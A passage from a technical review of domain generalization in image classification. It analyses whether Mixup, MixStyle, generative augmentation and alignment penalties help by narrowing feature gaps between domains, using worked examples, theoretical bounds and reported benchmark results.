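The random terms $\delta_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ average zero and come from the choice of partner and the variation in the weight. Since $\bar\theta$ lies between ½ and 1, every input moves toward the common mean and every label toward the average label. At $\alpha=1$, $\bar\theta$ is 0.75. At $\alpha=0.2$, a typical setting for ImageNet, it is 0.90, so the shrinkage is only 10%.

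To see how much overlap this creates, suppose the examples in two equally large domains are described by a single number, such as brightness. The number averages 0 in domain A and 4 in domain B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. With $\alpha=1$, the larger mixing weight is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1, so a blend's main example has an average weight of 75% and its partner 25%.

Random partners have an average value of 2. Blends with a main example from A therefore average $0.75\times0+0.25\times2=0.5$, and those with a main example from B average $0.75\times4+0.25\times2=3.5$. The difference between the means falls from 4 to 3. For domain A, the main example has an average square of 1 and the partner has an average square of 9, so the variance of the blends is

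$$E[\theta^2]\times1+E[(1-\theta)^2]\times9-0.5^2=0.583+0.750-0.250=1.083.$$

The standard deviation is 1.04, so the gap is 3/1.04, or about 2.9 standard deviations. If the partner always comes from the other domain, the means are 1 and 3 and the variance is 1, so the gap is 2 standard deviations.

| Training stream | Mean of A | Mean of B | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations | Best possible domain classifier |
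|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 97.7% |
| Random partners | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.04 | 2.9 | 92% |
| Partners from the other domain | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 84% |

With random partners, the overlap comes entirely from the random terms, which widen each domain. The shrinkage contributes nothing, because it multiplies both the distance between the domains and the spread within each by 0.75, so they stay four standard deviations apart. The first premise therefore supports the second less than it seems to. The shrinkage does still narrow the gap if the gap is measured in absolute units, for example as the difference between means.

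Mixing with random partners can't make the domains easier to tell apart, because it alters every input by the same procedure, whatever the input's domain. But the domains may still overlap very little. At $\alpha=0.2$, the gap in the example falls only to 3.5 standard deviations with random partners and to about 3 with partners from the other domain.

Real images also differ in many ways at once. Suppose A and B differ by four standard deviations in each of 100 unrelated features, which puts them 40 standard deviations apart. Mixing each example with a partner from the other domain at $\alpha=1$ cuts that gap to 3.4. Yet the best domain classifier still identifies the main example's domain 98.6% of the time, failing only when the two weights are nearly equal. The same mixing can therefore appear to remove most of the gap or almost none of it, depending on the measure.

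Blending examples with random partners also pulls the classes together, since the theorem applies to any groups in the data. Lu and colleagues treat this as a weakness of Mixup. In their drawings, the shrinkage makes classes overlap, which is one reason they add a loss term that pushes classes apart.

### Test inputs are not blended

At test time, the network receives unmixed images. In the example, inputs from A still average 0 and inputs from B average 4, so the gap is still four standard deviations. Any reduction in the gap between the domains' features has to come from what the network learned.

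A model trained on mixed data may have learned nothing new. Carratino and colleagues proved that Mixup doesn't change the best-fitting line in linear regression with squared error. Random blending multiplies the variance of the inputs and their covariance with the labels by the same factor, so the ratio that determines the slope stays the same. In the example, mixing reduces the gap in the training stream from 4 to 2.9, but the fitted model responds to the domain as it did before. The argument's first two premises are therefore true here, but the third is false.

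*On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020) analyses linear regression with a penalty on large weights, where Mixup has an effect because it shrinks the data relative to the penalty. This effect can occur without multiple domains, so a gain from Mixup on an unseen domain is not in itself evidence that the domains moved closer together.

Choosing partners from the other domain does change the regression. The slope of a line fitted to pooled data is a weighted average of the slope within the domains and the slope between the domain means. In the example, the slope between the means gets 80% of the weight in plain training and 67% with partners from the other domain. If brightness predicts "horse" only because domain B contains more horses, the model relies on brightness somewhat less, but still heavily.

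Neural networks offer the third premise more support. Carratino and colleagues approximated the Mixup loss for small perturbations and found that the random terms act as penalties on the network. With squared error, the main penalty at each training example is

$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla f(\tilde x_i)-J_i\rVert^2_{\Sigma_i}.$$

Here $\nabla f(\tilde x_i)$ is how fast the network's output changes around the shrunken input, $J_i$ is roughly the slope of a linear regression on the pooled data, and $\Sigma_i$ makes the penalty larger in directions where the training data vary more. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 with an approximation of this kind had nearly the same training and test curves as one trained with Mixup.

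The data often vary a lot along the direction from one domain to another. If the domain doesn't help to predict the label, $J_i$ is close to zero in that direction, and the penalty pushes the network to ignore it, as the third premise requires. If the domain does help to predict the label, the same penalty pushes the network to use that direction. On ColoredMNIST, random mixing should therefore encourage a network to use colour, which it shouldn't rely on in the test domain.

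To correct for the mismatch between blended training inputs and ordinary test inputs, Carratino and colleagues shrank each test input toward the training mean by the factor $\bar\theta$ and stretched the prediction back by the same factor. On ordinary ImageNet test images, this raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 77.5% to 77.6% at $\alpha=0.25$. On ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted versions of the images, it lowered accuracy from 46.6% to 46.4% at $\alpha=0.25$ and from 47.6% to 47.2% at $\alpha=0.5$. On corrupted CIFAR images, the correction did worse relative to ordinary Mixup as the corruption became more severe. On five other shifted test sets, accuracy changed by about 0.2 points or less. If mixing helped under distribution shift because it moves inputs toward the common mean, moving the test inputs the same way should have helped more than this.

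### The convex-hull assumption

The fourth premise is about the unseen domain, which training cannot change. *Learning Gradient-based Mixup towards Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization* (Peng and Pan, 2022) describes the usual reasoning, which is that blends fill the unseen regions inside the convex hull of the training domains, so a classifier trained on blends also works there. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle.

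The test domain's position relative to the training domains does matter. In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) trained on three of the angles 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° in a version of RotatedMNIST and tested on the fourth. Plain training scored 93.4% and 94.5% on 30° and 60°, but only 75.4% and 79.6% on 0° and 90°. It achieved the higher scores without any blended images, so they aren't evidence for mixing. Blending also wouldn't have produced the missing images. Averaging a 7 at 0° with the same 7 at 60° gives two faint, overlapping 7s, which look quite different from a 7 at 30°. Although 30° lies between 0° and 60°, the images at 30° lie outside the convex hull of the images at the other angles.

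Nearly all test images are outside the hull of the training images, because a new photo is almost never a weighted average of old ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as prediction inside this hull and points out that data varying in many directions require extrapolation even without any shift. The premise therefore has to concern something other than pixels.

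Theorists usually apply the idea to whole distributions. In *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) define the hull as the set of all mixtures of the training domains. A mixture of photos and sketches in this sense is a collection containing some of each, whereas Mixup overlays pairs of images, like double exposures.

In the two-domain example, half-and-half blends of A and B cluster around 2, and 84% of them fall between 1 and 3. Any mixture of A and B has a hump at 0, at 4, or at both, and only 16% of its values fall between 1 and 3. An unseen domain centred on 2 would be close to the blends and far from every mixture. Plain training already uses a mixture, because it pools the data from both domains. A theorem about mixtures therefore gives no reason to prefer mixing to plain training.

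Albuquerque and colleagues' bound for a classifier $h$ on an unseen domain $U$ is

$$e_U(h)\le\sum_i\pi_i e_i(h)+\gamma+\rho+m.$$

The first term is a weighted average of the errors on the training domains. $\gamma$ is the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest mixture of training domains, $\rho$ is the largest distance between any two training domains, and $m$ measures how much the correct labels differ between domains. Both distances are versions of the H-delta-H divergence. If the unseen domain is a mixture of the training domains and all domains share the same labelling rule, $\gamma$ and $m$ are zero, and only the training errors and $\rho$ remain. This appears to be a good reason to narrow the gap between training domains.

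But if the unseen domain is a mixture, which is the assumption that makes the bound look most useful, $\rho$ is unnecessary because the gap between domains adds nothing to the test error. For example, the error on a test set with 70% photos and 30% sketches is exactly 0.7 times the photo error plus 0.3 times the sketch error, however far apart photos and sketches are. This error can never exceed the error on the worse of the two.

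A low average error across the training domains still isn't enough, because it can hide a bad domain. With three equally large domains, an average of 5% is compatible with 15% on one of them. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, likewise caution that a low training error need not give a low test error even on mixtures. Their own bound keeps the unseen domain's position in view:

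$$e_U(h)\le\sum_i\pi_i e_i(h)+L\,W_1(U,\textstyle\sum_i\pi_i P_i).$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the mixture's data would have to move to match the unseen domain. $L$ is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the features, and $e_i$ and $e_U$ are average losses. The gap between training domains doesn't appear. Mixup could still help by making the network smoother, which would reduce $L$, but that explanation doesn't depend on narrowing the gap.

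*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) models the problem as a game in which an opponent repeatedly presents new test distributions, made by reweighting the training domains. Going beyond the hull of the training domains is much harder computationally than staying inside it, but doesn't need much more data. In both cases, plain training or a noisy variant of it has the best possible worst-case guarantee, so in this model a mixing method can do better only when the opponent doesn't choose the worst-case distributions.

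Recent theory still uses the hull assumption. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that make the slope and curvature of the loss similar across domains. It assumes that the unseen domain is a mixture of the training domains, and derives a bound on how badly a classifier can transfer to it, using only differences between training domains. Chen and colleagues concede that the assumption looks restrictive, but argue that it generally holds because a mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution. That fact doesn't support the assumption, because the approximation depends on being free to choose the number of Gaussians and where to put them, while a researcher with photos, paintings and cartoons has three fixed domains. For example, no mixture of Gaussians centred on 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, comes close to a Gaussian centred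 on 8.

### The coverage bound in the FIXED paper

Lu and colleagues' FIXED method mixes features after an objective has made them similar across domains, and their paper tries to prove that this covers more unseen domains. They start from a bound in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021). Sicilia and colleagues noticed that Albuquerque and colleagues' argument also works for some distributions that are not mixtures. For example, if A is uniform between 0 and 2 and B is uniform between 2 and 4, the argument covers a domain uniform between 1 and 3, because its weighted average distance from A and B is no more than the distance between A and B. $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of all distributions that meet this condition.

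Lu and colleagues replace the average distance to the separate domains with the distance to their mixture:

$$\mathcal{O}'=\Big\{S:\;d\Big(\sum_i\varphi_iP_i,\;S\Big)\le\rho\Big\},\qquad \rho=\max_{i,j}d(P_i,P_j),$$

where $d$ is the H-delta-H divergence, $P_i$ are the training domains and $\varphi_i$ are fixed weights that add up to 1. Their Proposition 4.2 gives the bound

$$e_U(h)\le\lambda'+\sum_i\varphi_ie_i(h)+\tfrac12\min_{S\in\mathcal{O}'}d(S,U)+\tfrac12\rho,$$

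where $\lambda'$ stands for the errors that even an ideal classifier would make. Proposition 4.3 shows that $\mathcal{O}'$ contains all of $\mathcal{O}$. A distribution's distance to the mixture can't exceed its average distance to the mixture's parts, so anything that meets Sicilia and colleagues' condition also meets the new one. A larger set may contain something closer to the unseen domain, which would make the third term smaller.

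The mathematics is correct but doesn't describe Mixup. Lu and colleagues describe the lines between domains in their diagram as Mixup, but the expression $\sum_i\varphi_iP_i$ is a mixture of distributions, like the earlier pile of photos and sketches. Both propositions hold for any set of domains and any training method, including plain training. In Lu and colleagues' tests on PACS, plain Mixup scored 80.9%, slightly below the 81.2% for plain training.

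The bound also leaves the most important quantities uncontrolled. Computing $\lambda'$ requires labels from the unseen domain, and computing the third term requires inputs from it. Reducing the fourth term can also increase the third, because $\mathcal{O}'$ is a ball around the mixture with radius $\rho$, and narrowing the gap between training domains shrinks the ball. Sicilia and colleagues identified this problem in their own bound, where DANN, which trains features to fool a domain classifier, can shrink the covered set until it no longer contains the member closest to the unseen domain.

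The two effects can cancel exactly. Suppose the unseen domain is 1.4 from the pooled training data, and the largest distance between training domains is 1.0. The nearest member of $\mathcal{O}'$ is then at least 0.4 from the unseen domain, so the last two terms add up to at least $0.2+0.5=0.7$. If training halves the gap between domains to 0.5, the nearest member is at least 0.9 away, and the sum is again at least $0.45+0.25=0.7$. By the triangle inequality, the sum is always at least half the distance from the pooled data to the unseen domain. Ben-David's older bound already gives that figure for plain training. Narrowing the gap between training domains therefore can't improve the guarantee unless it also brings the unseen domain closer to the pooled data.

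### Blending beyond the hull

If sketches lie outside the hull of photos, paintings and cartoons, one response is to make blends that also lie outside it. Peng and Pan's method, FGMix, does this with negative weights. It takes one example from each of $k$ training domains and works out how each would change the classifier if the classifier trained on it. Examples whose changes agree with the others get larger weights $a_i$, on the theory that they carry more of the information that domains share. FGMix then stretches the weights:

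$$\tilde a_i=s\,a_i-\frac{s-1}{k}.$$

With three domains, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a stretch $s$ of 3, the new weights are about 1.13, 0.23 and −0.37. They still add to 1, but the blend lies outside the triangle formed by the three examples. The labels keep the original weights because a negative weight would reward the network for errors, so the label no longer matches the position of the blend when the examples belong to different classes. The method uses two further terms to choose weights that keep the loss stable under small changes to the classifier and keep the blends from moving too far from the training features.

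Peng and Pan plotted the PACS features in two dimensions with sketches held out. Ordinary blends stayed inside the clusters of training examples and did not cover the region occupied by sketches, while FGMix covered more of it. This is direct but weak evidence against the fourth premise for ordinary mixing, because the plots used t-SNE, which distorts distances. A point inside a hull in such a plot may be outside it in the real feature space.

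The accuracy gain from extrapolation was small. Peng and Pan added the parts of FGMix one at a time on PACS and TerraIncognita, with and without averaging model weights. Stretching the mixing weights raised the average over the four set-ups from 68.2% to 68.5%, and in one of them accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Most of these scores varied by more than that between runs. The full method averaged 64.9% on five DomainBed datasets, compared with 64.0% for Manifold Mixup and 63.3% for plain training, but most of its improvement over random blending came from parts other than extrapolation. Peng and Pan say the large variance caused by extrapolation is perhaps its main limitation, because they have no way to steer it toward the right region. The training data don't indicate which direction out of the hull leads to an unseen domain such as sketches.

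### When a smaller gap doesn't reduce errors

Even if mixing made the features of all domains match, including the unseen one, errors could still rise, because domains may contain different proportions of each class. If two domains' features have the same distribution, the network must predict "dog" equally often in both. If dogs make up 80% of one domain and 20% of the other, the error rates of any classifier that uses these features must add up to at least 60 percentage points across the two domains. Sicilia and colleagues cite a proof of the general case.

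Sicilia and colleagues also warn that features discard information. Once the network has removed everything that differs between the two domains, there may be no classifier that does well on both, even if one existed for the original images. This loss increases the ideal error in the bound. They assume that the ideal error stays small because they know of no practical way to check.

### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

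Ilse and colleagues offer a rival explanation of why augmentation helps, in which the size of the gap is secondary. Suppose most photos of cows come from green Switzerland and most photos of camels from deserts. The country influences both the animal and the landscape, so a network can learn to recognize camels by their sand. The ideal remedy would be an experiment that moves some cows to the desert and photographs them there. Augmentation can replace the experiment if it changes the picture in the same way.

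They divide the features behind an image into those that depend on the domain, $h_d$, and those that depend on the label, $h_y$. A process $f$, such as a camera, turns both into an image. An augmentation successfully simulates an intervention if

$$\text{aug}(f(h_d,h_y))=f(\text{do}(h_d),h_y),$$

where $\text{do}(h_d)$ means setting the domain features at random, regardless of the label. In other words, altering the finished picture must give the same result as altering the landscape before taking it, with the animal unchanged. Rotating a digit meets this condition for RotatedMNIST.

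To choose augmentations, Ilse and colleagues train a separate domain classifier with each candidate, such as random rotation or hue changes. They keep the one that makes the classifier do worst on held-out data from the training domains, and any others statistically tied with it. They then train the real network with the selected augmentations and compare it with one trained with all the candidates.

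| Dataset | Plain training | Selected augmentations | All augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| ColoredMNIST, reversed domain | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS, with AlexNet | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

Within PACS, accuracy rose most when sketches were held out, from 54.1% to 72.2%. The method had selected changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and sketches have no colour. DomainBed applies colour changes by default, so plain training there already gets part of this benefit.

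The last column of the table is harder to explain by the gap alone. More augmentation should hide the domain at least as well, but on RotatedMNIST and PACS the network performed worse with it than with no augmentation. Random rotation was harmful on PACS even by itself. Rotating a picture of a horse doesn't change its label, but horses in pictures are usually upright, and the network had been using that orientation to recognize them.

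The selection rule still relies on a domain classifier, so it shares that measure's weaknesses. On ColoredMNIST, the two training domains differ only in how often colour agrees with the label, 80% or 90% of the time. In the two-bit version, the best domain classifier that sees only the image is right 52.5% of the time. An augmentation can lower that by at most 2.5 points, to chance, so candidate augmentations can differ only slightly on this measure. This may be why the rule picked small shifts in position along with changes of hue.

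Mixup is a poor intervention by Ilse and colleagues' standard, because it changes content as well as style. MixStyle, DSU and FACT come closer to meeting it, and MixStyle beat Mixup in Zhou and colleagues' tests on PACS. Mixup's result on TerraIncognita fits this account less well. In the DomainBed scores that Peng and Pan list, Mixup reached 47.9% and plain training reached 46.1%, although the 1.8-point difference equals plain training's margin of error.

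An augmentation can also help without fully meeting the condition. In an artificial regression task with five domain features and five label features, Ilse and colleagues added heavy noise to various combinations of them. Noise on all five domain features worked as well as removing those features. Noise on label features increased the error, but when the noise also covered at least three domain features, the error was still lower than under plain training. A method that damages both style and content, as Mixup does, can therefore still outperform plain training if the style is misleading enough.

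## Measured gaps, and whether a smaller gap means better accuracy

If mixing works by narrowing the gap between domains, models trained with mixing should have smaller gaps, and models with smaller gaps should be more accurate on unseen domains. Checking this requires measuring both the gap and the accuracy for the same model, but few papers report both.

### Filling the space between domains with generated images

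The most literal attempt to fill the space between domains is CDGA, the method in *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues, 2023). It uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text or other images. For each training image, CDGA generates a version in the style of every training domain, including the image's own, with a prompt such as "a cat in painting style". The label stays the same. With three training domains, the training set becomes four times as large. For domains that are hard to describe in words, such as hospitals, CDGA replaces the prompt with a second image of the same class. A variant, CDGA*, also uses a description of the test domain, which ordinary domain generalization doesn't allow.

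Hemati and colleagues examined the effect on PACS in four ways:

- They plotted the features of real and generated dogs in two dimensions, using t-SNE. Paintings redrawn as sketches landed between the real paintings and the real sketches.
- They counted near-duplicates, meaning original images whose features have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with at least one generated image.
- They compared domains by the curvature (Hessian) of the loss with respect to the weights of the classifier's final layer. With sketches held out, the difference between sketches and each training domain was smaller under CDGA than under plain training.
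- They estimated the diversity shift between the training set and each test domain with Ye and colleagues' procedure. It was lower with CDGA.

The curvature and diversity-shift charts concern the distance to the test domain and don't show whether the training domains moved closer to each other. The plot and the near-duplicate counts use features from CLIP, which stays fixed while the classifier trains, so they describe the images and can't show whether the classifier learned to ignore the domain.

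The curvature comes from the trained classifier, but it approaches zero wherever the classifier is confident. A classifier that is more confident in both domains can therefore show a smaller difference in curvature between them, even if its features are no better aligned.

Diversity shift has a different weakness. A few images can change it a lot, because it depends on whether the training set contains a feature at all. For example, if the training and test domains share no features, the shift is 1. Adding generated images that cover all the test domain's features lowers it to about 0.5, even if those images make up only 1% of the training set.

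Two-dimensional plots are even weaker evidence. t-SNE distorts distances, and adding generated images changes the layout of the real ones. A two-dimensional plot can also hide a large gap. Suppose two domains differ by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 200 unrelated features. A plot of any two features would show two clouds that overlap almost completely. A domain classifier using only those two features would be right at most 58% of the time, but one using all 200 could be right 98% of the time. The same caution applies to the feature-overlap plots in papers that combine mixing with invariance objectives.

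CDGA did improve accuracy. With training-domain validation, it scored 88.5% on PACS against 85.5% for plain training, and 68.2% against 66.5% on OfficeHome. On DomainNet it scored 43.1% against 40.9%, although Hemati and colleagues could do only one run with one hyperparameter setting there.

Filling the space between domains probably explains only a small part of CDGA's improvement. As a control, Hemati and colleagues generated new images from each original image and its class name, with no guidance from another domain. The control scored 87.5% on PACS, so two of CDGA's three points of improvement didn't need cross-domain guidance. Under the other two selection rules, CDGA's lead over the control was only 0.3 and 0.1 points. The comparison is imperfect because a prompt that names no style leaves the generator free to change the style. Generating more images also helped, even without new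 pairs of domains. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 73.9% when the number of generated images per original and domain increased from one to four. Stable Diffusion also adds information from its own enormous training set, which Mixup cannot do.

Getting closer to the test domain didn't reliably improve accuracy either. CDGA* adds a description of the test domain, which produced more near-duplicates of test images. With the description, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.6% when cartoons were held out, but went from 84.8% to 84.3% when sketches were held out. The description didn't help on sketches under the other two selection rules either.

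### Gaps measured under mixing

*DomainDrop* (Guo, Qi and Shi, 2023) directly compares the gap among training domains numerically across several methods. Its own method trains domain classifiers on the network's intermediate features and randomly switches off channels, favouring those that reveal the most about the domain, without any mixing. To show that this narrows the gap, the paper computes a divergence score for each method on PACS with a ResNet-18, both among the training domains and between the training domains and the unseen one. Two of the methods, MixStyle and FACT, mix styles. RSC mutes the most predictive features, and PLACE drops random channels.

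| Method | Divergence among training domains (×10) | Divergence from unseen domain (×10) | PACS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 9.38 | 7.25 | 81.0% |
| FACT | 9.00 | 7.27 | 84.5% |
| RSC | 8.81 | 7.20 | 85.2% |
| MixStyle | 7.53 | 6.23 | 83.7% |
| PLACE | 6.45 | 6.17 | 84.5% |
| DomainDrop | 5.15 | 4.09 | 86.7% |

(The table omits a seventh method, because the name and the reference in the original point to different papers.)

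MixStyle reduced the divergence among training domains by 20%, so mixing can narrow the measured gap. FACT reduced it by only 4% and left the divergence from the unseen domain unchanged, yet it was more accurate than MixStyle. Plain training has the widest gap and the lowest accuracy, and DomainDrop has the narrowest gap and the highest accuracy, but among the methods in between, a narrower gap does not consistently go with higher accuracy. For example, FACT and PLACE have the same accuracy, with divergences of 9.00 and 6.45.

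The accuracies are only roughly comparable. Zhou and colleagues published the MixStyle figure using a set-up in which plain training scored 79.5% rather than 81.0%, and FACT's figure includes the effect of its teacher network. Even with fully comparable accuracies, six methods on one dataset would be too few to establish a relationship between gap size and accuracy.

We know of no comparable measurement for Mixup, Manifold Mixup or inter-domain Mixup, although one may exist. The claim that these methods narrow the gap between training domains in a network's features therefore rests on theory and plots.

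Most of MixStyle's benefit seems to come from breaking the link between an image's style and its content, with little added by filling the space between styles. Two of Zhou and colleagues' tests suggest this. In one, they replaced each image's style completely with its partner's instead of blending the two. This creates no intermediate styles, yet PACS accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.1%, still well above plain training. In the other, they raised $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4, which places more of the blends well between the two styles, and accuracy fell to 81.7%.

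In *Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2019) measured the gap under SagNet, a method related to MixStyle. SagNet blends channel means and standard deviations as MixStyle does, with a uniformly distributed weight. It also trains a second branch to predict the class from style alone, and trains the early layers to make that branch fail. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet photos from 16 broad classes and tested it on 1,280 artificial images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

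When Nam and colleagues gave the adversarial term more weight, the proxy A-distance between the photos and the artificial images fell at the network's second-to-last layer, and the network relied more on shape. The experiment had only one training domain, so this distance is between training and test data. It varied the adversarial term, so the decline isn't evidence about the effect of mixing alone. Their formula for the distance, $2(1-\epsilon)$, gives 1 rather than 0 for domains that a classifier can't tell apart, so the values aren't directly comparable with those in other papers.

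Nam and colleagues note that raising the adversarial weight does not always improve accuracy, because a higher weight makes the network harder to train. In the DomainBed scores that Hemati and colleagues list, SagNet beat plain training by 0.8 points on PACS and 1.6 on OfficeHome, but trailed it by 0.6 on DomainNet.

### Raising the pressure to align

Papers also use "gap" to mean the drop in accuracy from training domains to unseen domains, rather than a distance between features. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) observes that specialized methods have a smaller drop than plain training on most problems, but also lower accuracy on unseen domains. For example, a model that scores 92% on its training domains and 84% on a new one drops 8 points, while a model that scores 97% and 86% drops 11 points but is more accurate on both. According to the paper, an extra penalty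 can make the model fit its training data less well, which lowers its accuracy on both training and unseen domains.

A cleaner test of feature gaps varies only how strongly training aligns the domains. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) ran this test on one split of PACS in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. Their network contains six small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that weights them for each image. A penalty discourages differences between domains within the same class. They raised its weight from 0 to 10 and also trained a classifier to identify the domain from the features, given the class.

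| Penalty weight | Class-wise discrepancy | Domain classifier accuracy | Accuracy on unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0548 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0262 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0251 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0219 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.0211 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

Both measures of the gap fell at every step, while accuracy on the unseen domain rose by 2.5 points and then collapsed. At a weight of 10, the domain classifier was close to chance (33% for three training domains), and so was the main classifier (14% for seven equally common classes). At the best setting, the domain classifier was still right 89.5% of the time, so the most accurate network was far from domain-invariant.

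The two measures also show the domains moving closer at different penalty weights, so reporting only one could give quite a different picture of the same networks, depending on which was chosen. The first small penalty halved the discrepancy but lowered the domain classifier's accuracy by less than one point, and accuracy on the unseen domain didn't change. Raising the weight from 0.001 to 1 reduced the discrepancy by only another 20% but lowered the domain classifier's accuracy by 17 points.

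This experiment did not use mixing, which may never constrain a network as strongly as the harshest penalties did. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment that raises the strength of Mixup or MixStyle step by step and records the feature gap and accuracy each time.

Other results from the paper are more favourable to alignment. Nguyen and colleagues used the router to determine which domains each expert should align for each class. On PACS, a network with the same architecture scored 89.1% without any alignment, 87.1% when every pair of domains was aligned, and 90.9% with the full selective method. On the combinations of expert, class and domains selected for alignment, the discrepancy was 0.096, compared with 0.234 for the controls. A smaller gap therefore accompanied higher accuracy, but only on the selected combinations. Selective alignment also needed the two training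 terms that keep the routing confident and balanced. Without them it scored 89.0%, no better than the network without alignment.

### Aligned features and useful features

A network can lose class information along with domain information because the same feature often carries both. Suppose a network describes each image by one number, such as line thickness. In photos, the value is 0 for dogs and 1 for horses. In sketches, it is 1 for dogs and 2 for horses. A value of 1 then means "horse" in photos and "dog" in sketches.

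If the next layer must treat each class alike in both domains, it has to give 0 and 1 the same output so that dogs match, and 1 and 2 the same output so that horses match. All three values then have the same output, so a classifier can't tell dogs from horses. Without that requirement, a classifier could call 0 a dog and 2 a horse and guess at 1, which would be right 75% of the time if the four groups were equally common.

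If the network also had a feature that identified sketches, it could subtract 1 from their line thickness and classify every image correctly. The corrected feature would be useful and perfectly aligned, but the network needs domain information to compute it. This correction is less helpful for an unseen domain, where the network hasn't learned how much to subtract.

A strong penalty can also make collapse the cheapest solution. With seven classes, a network that maps every image to the same point has a discrepancy of zero and can keep its classification loss at or below $\ln 7\approx1.95$ by predicting all classes equally. Let a useful representation have classification loss $L$ and discrepancy $D$. With penalty weight $w$, collapse gives the lower total loss once

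$$wD>\ln 7-L.$$

For any useful representation with some remaining discrepancy, a large enough weight satisfies this condition.

Adding training domains tightens the invariance constraint. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the best representation for a set of domains is exactly invariant within each class, the best one for a larger set can't carry more information about the label. They tested the effect of adding domains on rotated, coloured digits, with a fixed total number of training images and a penalty from CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains. With 17 training domains, accuracy was 69.4% at a penalty weight of 1 and 59.8% at a weight of 500. Accuracy was even lower with only three domains, where every version scored about 51%, roughly chance, because the training data did too little to favour shape over colour.

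The argument for alignment is sound under stronger conditions. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) prove that if each class has the same feature distribution in all training and test domains, a network that makes no errors on the training domains also makes none on the test domains. This condition cannot be checked during training because it includes the unseen test domains.

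They measured the gap by training a linear classifier to identify the domain from the last hidden layer, and compared plain training with several invariance methods. On a version of ColoredMNIST where each domain gives the digits its own colours, every method, including plain training, made the training domains indistinguishable. The unseen domain usually remained easy to identify, and the error on it was usually above 80%. The exception was a penalty on any statistical dependence between features and domain. At a weight near 1, it also made the unseen domain indistinguishable, and the error there fell to 9%, the same as on the training domains. Stronger penalties made the features collapse.

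On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, Galstyan and colleagues found no correlation between error on the unseen hospital and how easily a classifier could identify the hospitals. In the better models, the largest source of error was that the features no longer separated tumour from healthy tissue on the unseen hospital's slides. Even a classifier fitted to that hospital's labels couldn't fully separate them, so aligning the hospitals' features more closely wouldn't have been enough.

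Galstyan and colleagues then took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, froze its features and fitted only a linear classifier for tumours. The hospitals were still easy to tell apart in these features, but the error on the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch on the slides. The two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, not only in alignment, and Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link between invariance and poor features is unclear. The result does show that a classifier can work well on a new hospital even when its features can be used to identify which hospital each slide came from.

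## How much of the gain comes from which examples are paired

Selective mixing blends only pairs of examples that meet a rule, such as "same class, different domain". The rule determines what the blends look like and also changes how often the network sees each class and domain. Experiments that keep the selected pairs but skip the blending show that the changed sampling accounts for part of the gain, and for all of it on at least one dataset. Papers that propose selective mixing usually attribute the gain to the blends.

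### LISA's pairing rules

The standard example is LISA, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. LISA blends inputs and labels by the Mixup formula and chooses the pairs by one of two rules:

- *Intra-label:* the examples have the same class but come from different domains.
- *Intra-domain:* the examples come from the same domain but have different classes.

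For each batch, LISA picks the intra-label rule with probability $p_{\text{sel}}$ and the intra-domain rule otherwise. Yao and colleagues chose $p_{\text{sel}}$ by cross-validation, using 0.5 on three datasets with two domains each and 1.0 (intra-label pairs only) on six others. They suggest that intra-domain pairs help most when the domain strongly predicts the label, and intra-label pairs when there are many domains or the link between domain and label is weak. The mixing weights come from a Beta(2,2) distribution, so most blends contain a substantial share of both examples.

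Both rules aim to break misleading links between domain and label. In Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A network can do well in training by using the background, then fail on a waterbird over land. Intra-label pairs combine two birds of the same class, one over water and one over land, so blends from both classes contain some of each background. Intra-domain pairs combine a waterbird and a landbird over the same kind of background. The label then varies with the mixing weight while the background stays the same, so the background can't predict the label.

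Yao and colleagues prove a version of this argument for linear regression with two equally common classes and two equally common domains. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average inputs of the two classes within one domain, which they assume is the same in both domains. Let $\tilde\Delta$ be the difference between the classes in the pooled data. The covariance between input and label is then

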